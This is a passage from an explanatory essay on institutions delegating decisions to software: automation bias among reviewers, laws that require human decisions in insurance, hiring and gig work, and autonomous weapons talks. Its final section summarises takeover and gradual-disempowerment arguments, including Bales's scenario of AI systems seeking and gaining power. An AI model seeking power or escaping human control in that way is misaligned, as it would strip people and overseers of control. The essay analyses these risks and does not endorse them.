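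Reviewers also need the power to disagree. Allegheny's staff had it, although a supervisor had to approve some of their decisions. The naviHealth staff whose target was to stay within 1% of nH Predict's forecasts had much less. But this power does not ensure good decisions. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that they are harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988 rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

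One improvement is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Green considers this promising. The aircraft experiments worked this way, while Wilson's participants saw the résumés and recommendations together, which may partly explain why the results differ so much. Recording a judgment first would take longer, though, and much of the money institutions save by using software comes from not having someone judge every case from the beginning.

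Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes when software is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the error rate in the example falls from 20% to 5%, and reviewers become complacent and catch 10% of the mistakes instead of half. The number of wrong outcomes before appeals falls from 100 to 45 per 1,000 cases. People are better off overall, but the reviewers now correct only five cases, so the institution can hardly cite them as a serious safeguard.

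An institution could test its reviewers by deliberately giving them files with known mistakes, as happened by accident in Allegheny. It could add 100 such files to their normal work, count how many mistakes they catch, and correct the rest before they affect anyone. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into their X-ray scans.

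## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Lawmakers mostly limit the power of software over people in one of four ways. They can require a person to make the decision. They can let software decide but require the institution to give notice and reasons. They can require the institution to test the software for bias. Or they can set no rules for the software itself and hold whoever used it liable for the result.

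Because reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes, a law that only requires human review may change very little. Some newer laws therefore also specify what the reviewer must do.

### Refusals that only a clinician may make

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the individual patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is medically necessary. The following month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long someone will need care, but may not stop paying because of the prediction alone. A physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review any decision to deny care on medical grounds.

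This is aimed at tools like nH Predict. If the tool forecasts a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip, the insurer has to find out how she is doing on day 17. But an insurer could have its staff open every file and still expect them to end most stays close to the forecast, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

The inspector general's figures on nursing facility admissions come from June 2024, the rule's sixth month in effect. Insurers reversed 95% of the denials that people appealed, so they may often have looked carefully at the individual patient only after an appeal.

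California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to any software an insurer uses to review care, so it would cover a simple code-matching system like Cigna's PxDx as well as AI. Only a physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change care on medical grounds, and that person must consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. A doctor who signed 50 denials at once without opening a file would break this law.

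Arizona and Maryland have passed similar laws. Texas went further in 2025 and barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". This wording avoids the weakness of "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

These state laws leave out many patients. Federal law overrides them for Medicare Advantage, and they generally don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, an arrangement that covers most Americans with insurance through work. Neither the federal rule nor SB 1120 requires insurers to publish how long reviewers spend on a file or how often they disagree with the software, so the public knows little about compliance.

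### Dismissals that only a person may decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. Workers can also contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

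Under the directive, the people who oversee the software must also have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. By contrast, the families suing UnitedHealth allege that it disciplined staff who departed from the algorithm's forecasts.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, and Haász adds Lithuania (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. In September the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound).

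A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into national law, so a driver in Berlin will have to wait. The EU's top court can fine countries that do this late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

Drivers already have some protection under older law. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands had not yet adopted the directive, so the regulators presumably relied on the GDPR. The fine is more than a thousand times the €584,000 in penalties that Uber owed two drivers in 2023. This suggests that enforcing an existing prohibition can matter more than wording a new one better.

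It is uncertain how many platform workers lose their accounts wrongly. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. If the respondents were typical, about 150 of every 1,000 platform workers would have lost their accounts wrongly at some point, but people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

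Attempts to pass a comparable law for US employees have mostly failed. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He thought its notice requirements were too broad and wanted to see how the state privacy agency's new rules worked first. A federal No Robot Bosses Act, introduced in the Senate in 2023, never received a vote.

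### Notice, reasons and a second look

Colorado's 2024 law was the first broad state AI law in the United States. It would have required companies to assess and manage the risk that their systems discriminate, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the risk assessments and focuses on what companies must tell people and what people can ask for.

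Suppose the man whom the software ranked 212th applies for a job in Denver in 2027. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting him, it must explain the decision and the ranking's role in it. He can then have a wrong date in his work history corrected, but not the score itself.

He can also ask for a person to reconsider his application. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the outcome, look at the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the software. These requirements match much of what the research on reviewers recommends. But the employer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 260 applicants whose applications the recruiter never read asked for a review, and each review took five minutes, the total would be nearly 22 hours. The employer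 might well argue that this is unreasonable for a job it has already filled.

He cannot sue under this law either. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they apply. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this statement isn't binding.

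California's privacy agency has written rules that take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two states.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools count | Those that affect the outcome and are more than a trivial factor | Those whose output the business uses without human involvement |
| Small companies | Covered | Mostly exempt |
| Insurance and public benefits | Covered, with large exemptions for insurers | Not among the covered areas |
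| Human review | On request after a bad outcome, if commercially reasonable | An appeal to a person, or the choice to opt out beforehand |
| Exception for hiring | None of this kind | No appeal or opt-out if the tool only assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate |

Under California's rules, a company can avoid these duties by involving a person, much as it can under Article 22. But the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who stopped reading at number 40 did no such analysis for number 212, so that applicant could argue that the software decided his case. If he succeeded, he would be entitled to notice and could ask how the software used his data, but the hiring exception might still deny him an appeal.

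Colorado's wider definition protects insurance customers less than the table suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to its separate law on insurance algorithms. Organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, are also largely exempt. The firm also interprets the definition as excluding many systems that don't use machine learning, so it might not cover a rule engine like Tennessee's TEDS.

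### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants to have an independent auditor check the tool every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices.

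Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, so these low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer can say that its recruiter's judgment counts for more than the ranking, but that can be true only of the 40 applicants whose applications she read.

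The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the city agency in charge had found one. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

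Even if every employer complied fully, applicants would learn less than they might expect. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers. For example, a tool might select 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women at one company, and 200 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women at another. Women are selected at 0.6 times the men's rate at the first company, but the combined data give a ratio of 1.0, because 400 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women were selected overall.

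In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also identify the reliability of the data and the choice of groups as problems. Their company makes software for these audits, so it has a commercial interest in the audits but no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

Colorado took a different approach to insurance with a 2021 law that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms that unfairly discriminate, for instance by race. The state regulator writes the detailed rules for one type of insurance at a time. It began with life insurers in 2023 and extended its rules on managing such systems to car and health insurers in 2025. Insurers generally don't record race, so a draft testing rule would have required life insurers to estimate it from names and addresses. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals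 but can reveal gaps between racial groups across many thousands of people. Insurers report their findings to the regulator, so customers don't see them.

### Liability whatever the tool

Illinois amended its civil rights law to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions from 1 January 2026. Employers must also give notice that they use AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer gains little by replying that a person made the final decision, since the law concerns the effect of using the tool. California rules in force since October 2025 apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. Such records could have helped the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, who lacked the ages of other applicants.

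In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, found that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders because its system cut their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The riders did not have to show that anyone had intended to penalise them. The same reasoning would help the Meta employees if they can prove that Meta's software counted leave against them.

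Colorado's new law also tries to stop companies from shifting responsibility to each other. In discrimination cases, liability depends on how much each party was at fault, and the law voids contract terms that shift that liability to the other party. A developer is generally not liable if a customer uses its tool for an unintended purpose.

Liability under discrimination law gives institutions a reason to check even tools that no legislator has thought of. But somebody has to discover the harm, prove it and pay for a lawyer. These laws also don't cover ordinary mistakes, so an employer that rejects someone because software misread a date has usually broken none of them.

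### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act combines several of these techniques. It classes as "high-risk" AI used to recruit or evaluate workers, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Makers of these systems must check their data for possible bias, keep records and design the systems so that a person can understand and override them. Employers and insurers that use the systems must assign trained people with the authority to override them. The Act also mentions automation bias. Its high-risk list does not include car and home insurance or private insurers' decisions on claims.

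These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law postponing them, which took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The GDPR still applies, but there is no compliance with the high-risk duties to measure yet.

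### Federal pressure on the states

The US government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. According to LawFuel, this was the first time federal officials had tried to have a state's AI law struck down. The department argued that provisions meant to promote diversity treated people differently because of characteristics such as race, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 27 April, a judge approved an agreement to pause enforcement of the law.

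The legislature then passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Federal pressure was probably not the main reason. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and that industry had opposed it ever since. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to a wider worry about over-regulation, reflected in Trump's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay.

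The court's order also covers the replacement law, barring the attorney general from acting on violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. If the order still stands in January, companies in Colorado will have new duties that nobody can enforce.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on weapons therefore depend on the laws of war, national policies such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and any new treaty.

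States have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 parties. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

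On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news site Jurist.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its legal argument has some merit, since those laws forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. But they don't specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it.

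Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. In October, 163 countries had voted for a non-binding UN resolution on the subject.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. It wants states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, and has long called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", since the need for consensus ruled out anything stronger.

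Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. But the United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty, and a new one would bind them only if they agreed to it.

A treaty might also leave out much of the software already used in war. The UN's description of autonomous weapons, like the Pentagon's definition, covers only weapons that attack without human intervention. Lavender and Maven propose targets that a person formally approves, so neither system would meet these definitions, even if the approval took only 20 seconds.

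## Will machines be given more power?

Lavender, an Israeli military system, used surveillance data to rate people. It had no goals of its own, and officers decided how high a rating had to be for someone to be targeted and how long to spend checking it. Anyone who predicts that machines will get more power first has to explain in what sense they have any now.

### Whose power it is

One view is that institutions keep all the power and use software to avoid blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The Detroit detective who faced discipline over a wrong facial recognition match is a fairly good example.

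Blame can also fall on nobody. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a rule or system makes a decision and the affected person cannot reach anyone able to change it. For example, an airline gate agent applies a rebooking policy written by managers who never meet the passenger. Borrowers caught between SCHUFA and the banks were in much the same position.

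This view fits Cigna well, because its officials added a nerve test to the PxDx list to save money and the software carried out their plan. The view fits Tennessee's Medicaid system less well, because TennCare was responsible for DiJuana Davis losing her coverage but had not chosen that outcome.

An employer who lets a manager hire staff can take back that power at any time, but until then the manager decides who gets hired. Software can hold power in the same limited sense without having any aims. In practice, it matters more whether the institution knows which decisions its software is making, and whether it could still take back the power to make them.

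### Losing influence to nobody

People can also lose influence without anyone else gaining it. Suppose 12 insurers cover a hillside town with many old roofs, and each sets a threshold for roof scores that makes sense for its own business. Two years later, half the homeowners cannot get insurance. No insurer wanted this, and no program was designed to cause it. An insurer that relaxed its threshold alone would attract the owners of all the worst roofs, so none has much reason to go first.

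In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. Domination means someone has illegitimate power to get you to do things you otherwise would not. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit does not dominate the players. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, for instance because you cannot get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

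A warehouse worker who hurries to meet a target is under somebody's power, and a patient who loses her insurance before an operation is to some extent incapacitated. Neither is disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because people still choose the targets and the eligibility rules. Even rule by a dictator would not count, since a human would still be in charge.

For most of the paper, Bales assumes that AI systems will seek power and get it, though he guesses that they will not seek it insatiably. He mentions only briefly that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and shape. In a footnote, he adds that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, but he does not pursue this. That possibility does not require any machine to seek power, and it is closer to the case of the hillside town.

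### The argument for growth

The argument that institutions will delegate more and more power rests on four claims:

1. Software can make more kinds of decisions than before, and at lower cost.
2. Institutions that delegate decisions gain an advantage over those that do not.
3. Requiring a person's approval does not stop software from deciding in practice.
4. Institutions rarely take a decision back once they have delegated it.

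If all four are true, delegated power will grow even if nobody plans it. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### Longer tasks at lower prices

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

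The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences in people's speed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

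Decisions about people differ from most of these tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR has also begun to test judgment, with much weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

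Other tests on real work had similar results. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the research group tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison casts doubt on the extrapolations more than on METR's own measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of any office job.

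Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them by rewarding correct answers. An insurer has no such check on whether a patient needed three more weeks of care, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The recent gains may therefore improve how well software reads a patient's file more than how well it judges the case. That would still be a large change, because reading takes up much of a reviewer's time.

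Prices have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. Cheap models also spread widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

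Suppose an insurer pays a dollar today to have a model read a long medical file. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same reading will cost about eight cents next year. Cheap reading would remove Cigna's excuse for refusing small claims unread, but it could also make many more claims worth refusing.

### Power given to simple models

Institutions delegated decisions to machines before capable AI was available. Software as simple as PxDx or Tennessee's TEDS can refuse a claim or end someone's insurance, so machines' limited ability did not hold back delegation.

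In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues studied systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems, and examined eight closely. The eight included HireVue's hiring platform and Velogica, which life insurers use to decide whom to cover and at what price. Velogica's developer advertised that people underwrite fewer than 5% of applications.

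Wang and colleagues argue that such systems share seven flaws, some in the prediction itself, that better engineering cannot easily fix. ImpactPro, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs but predicted their health costs instead. People who have had trouble getting care may be very ill and still have low costs. A more powerful model would predict costs better but still miss these patients.

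Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. A court may set higher bail because a score predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the higher bail can make reoffending more likely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) also objects that developers design many automated decision systems as if prediction were the whole problem. Wang and her three co-authors also contributed to that paper.

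Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. Their post *AI cannot predict the future* lists 27 questions that campaigners can use to challenge these systems. Human judgment has some of the same flaws, since a judge who sets bail also has to guess what a defendant will do. But judges do not usually promise the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that sellers of these systems advertise.

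The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on that paper, later drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same survey. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables. They take this as evidence that AI spreads slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences, partly because nobody can test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used.

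This is good evidence that new methods spread slowly, but much weaker evidence that machines gain power slowly. An insurer that replaces its underwriters with a simple formula has delegated as much power as one that replaces them with the latest model. The first claim in the argument for growth is therefore true but matters less than it seems. Better models mainly expand the range of decisions an institution could delegate, to include those that used to require someone to read a letter or listen to an interview.

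### Who pays for the errors

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms to come under intense pressure to hand authority to AI. Training a human expert takes years, while copying a trained system takes only computing power, and the copy does not get tired. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but few similar obligations apply to software. Kulveit and colleagues think a company that insists on strict human oversight could eventually become uncompetitive. They expect similar pressure on states, which fear falling behind their rivals.

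Delegation can also be very expensive. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm, in use from 2013, that led to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents and left some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the accusations rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to contest them. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal. Uber was fined €825 million for automated dismissals.

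An institution profits from delegating decisions to machines when it saves more than it has to pay for their mistakes. Suppose an insurer saves $10 million a year by automating refusals, and wrong refusals cost patients $30 million. If appeals and lawsuits make the insurer repay a tenth of that, it is still $7 million better off, although the insurer and patients together are $20 million worse off. The insurer has a financial reason to stop only if it must repay more than a third of the patients' losses.

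Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can end a race to cut corners by making companies bear the costs of cutting them. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that social media has gone differently, because researchers still disagree about which harms its algorithms caused.

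Insurance and hiring are more like social media than like cars, because their errors are harder to see. A car crash is public, and everyone can see which car was involved, but a rejected job applicant does not know whether software misread a date, and most patients never appeal. Attackers in war suffer least from their errors, since the families of the dead in Minab cannot vote in American elections or switch to another supplier. The pressure to delegate is therefore probably strongest where victims are least able to hold anyone accountable, and better technology will not change that.

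### Approval by a person

The two camps largely agree about the third claim. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if a person must approve every action, usually either the person becomes a "rubber stamp" or a less safe competitor that skips the approval wins.

The objection is that good review exists, as the Medicare physicians in Texas and the child welfare staff in Allegheny County showed.

But such review costs money. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 30 minutes and properly reviewing the software's recommendation takes 20, the software saves a third of the work. An insurer whose staff click "approve" after two seconds saves nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues include a similar problem with appeals among their seven flaws, because giving people a fair chance to contest decisions uses up much of the efficiency that justified the system. Good review can survive if the law requires it and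 someone checks that it happens, but otherwise competition will tend to weaken it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on other kinds of control. An institution can audit a system before using it and periodically afterwards, and monitor it so that a person steps in when it behaves unexpectedly. The institution can also make the system fall back on a safe default when it fails. For example, a Medicaid programme could keep people insured when its records conflict, instead of sending a letter with a deadline. These measures are sensible and would probably have prevented many of the errors in Tennessee. But the software would still decide most individual cases, so the measures make delegation safer without reducing it. They will not satisfy anyone who thinks a person should judge each dismissal or refusal.

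### Products withdrawn, functions kept

How far delegation could go depends heavily on whether the fourth claim is true. Suppose institutions delegate ten new functions to machines every year. If they never take any back, machines will hold 100 after ten years, and the number will keep rising. If they take back half of the existing ones each year, the total will never exceed 20.

Institutions do withdraw automated tools. In 2017 Epic, an American health technology company, released software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic advertised an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals used the software. A 2021 study found a score of 0.63, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the tool missed two thirds of cases. One reason was that developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already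 prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that came too late for a useful prediction. Epic stopped selling the tool in that form.

A machine can keep a task even after a particular product is withdrawn. Epic withdrew a one-size-fits-all product for predicting sepsis, but a hospital could still predict it with software fitted to its own patients. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude but went on using Maven with other suppliers' models.

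Houston is a better example of people taking back a function, because the settlement there covered any score that teachers could not verify, whichever company had calculated it. Oregon is harder to classify. After reports of racial bias in a similar tool in Allegheny County, the state stopped using its own tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate. Somebody still had to make those decisions, so whether staff regained that power depends on what replaced the tool.

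Taking a function back from software can also be expensive. If a caseworker needed half an hour for each of TennCare's roughly 100,000 monthly renewals, the state would have to hire more than 300 full-time staff. A life insurer that now sends only 5% of applications to a person would need 20 times as many human reviews to cover them all. It might not find enough underwriters, because people stop training for jobs they expect software to do. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can begin before the software does the job well.

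Delegation can be reversed, but a list of withdrawn products makes this look easier than it is. Houston gave up its scores only after a union brought a constitutional case, and most of the people in this history had neither a union nor a constitutional right to rely on.

### Two forecasts

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes the argument that machines will gain more power well beyond insurance and hiring. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, so businesses have had customers with wages to spend. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and soldiers who are willing to follow orders.

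If AI does most of the work, institutions depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. People's loss of economic influence can spread to politics, because rich companies can use their money to influence laws. People might permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and humanity might even die out. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed anyone.

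The value of human participation is clearest in armies. Soldiers can refuse an order, and they can talk about it afterwards, as officers who worked with Lavender did. If the system had needed no officers, nobody could have refused to take part, and there would have been fewer witnesses.

Permanent disempowerment is still a very large step from delegated decisions. AI would have to replace human labour almost everywhere, and governments would have to stop responding to voters as a result. Insurance software and targeting systems are evidence that competition and cost can push people out of individual decisions, but not that voters have lost the power to change the rules. The Colorado legislature and the European Union have both changed theirs recently. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the danger as serious but its likelihood as very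 uncertain. It also lists the objection that advanced AI might help solve the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects too, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which can only happen so fast. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. People use AI far more today, but trying a tool is still different from relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

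*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the forecast that AI's effects will be slow even if the technology keeps improving rapidly, because the obstacles lie in institutions and laws. Neither a new breakthrough nor METR's doubling time therefore counts against this forecast. That makes it consistent, but only evidence about deployment can test it.

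Some of that evidence is already unfavourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. They wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation. AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Maven in the US military have both spread quickly since. But their analysis explicitly excludes military AI, so these cases limit the scope of the forecast more than they refute it. The limit is considerable, because delegated power has lately grown fastest in war.

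### What the critics of both have added

Several replies to Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of their timetable but object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is a strange description of the forecast if it allows for systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades.

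According to *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires each round of AI progress to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. The paper also raises the possibility that an AI that becomes extremely good at a few tasks will acquire general skills and then need much less real-world experience for other tasks. If that happened, an insurer could adopt a system without the years of trial and error that cars required.

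Slow change is compatible with the *gradual* disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since people could lose their influence in 40 years rather than five. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that, if their view of AI is right, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter more than catastrophic risks. The two groups disagree mainly about whether institutions will correct their mistakes along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor think that markets and regulators mostly will, while Kulveit and colleagues think that these institutions will gradually lose their reasons to do so.

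The two camps can agree on the laws already in force. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic early safety laws does not apply to laws that address present harms. Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

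### Measurements that would tell them apart

Neither work makes a detailed forecast for claims handling, dismissals or air strikes. The table applies their general reasoning to each.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor | A measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers that review refusals carefully lose business to cheaper rivals | Simple models persist, and regulation makes insurers pay for errors | Share of refusals for which a person opened the file, with an audited error rate |
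| Work | Software settles more hiring and dismissal, and staff lose bargaining power | More people supervise AI, and badly controlled tools fail commercially | Share of rejected applications and dismissals that a person judged |
| War | States delegate more to keep up with rivals, and fewer soldiers can refuse | No forecast | Share of proposed targets that officers reject, and of strikes in which software chose the target |

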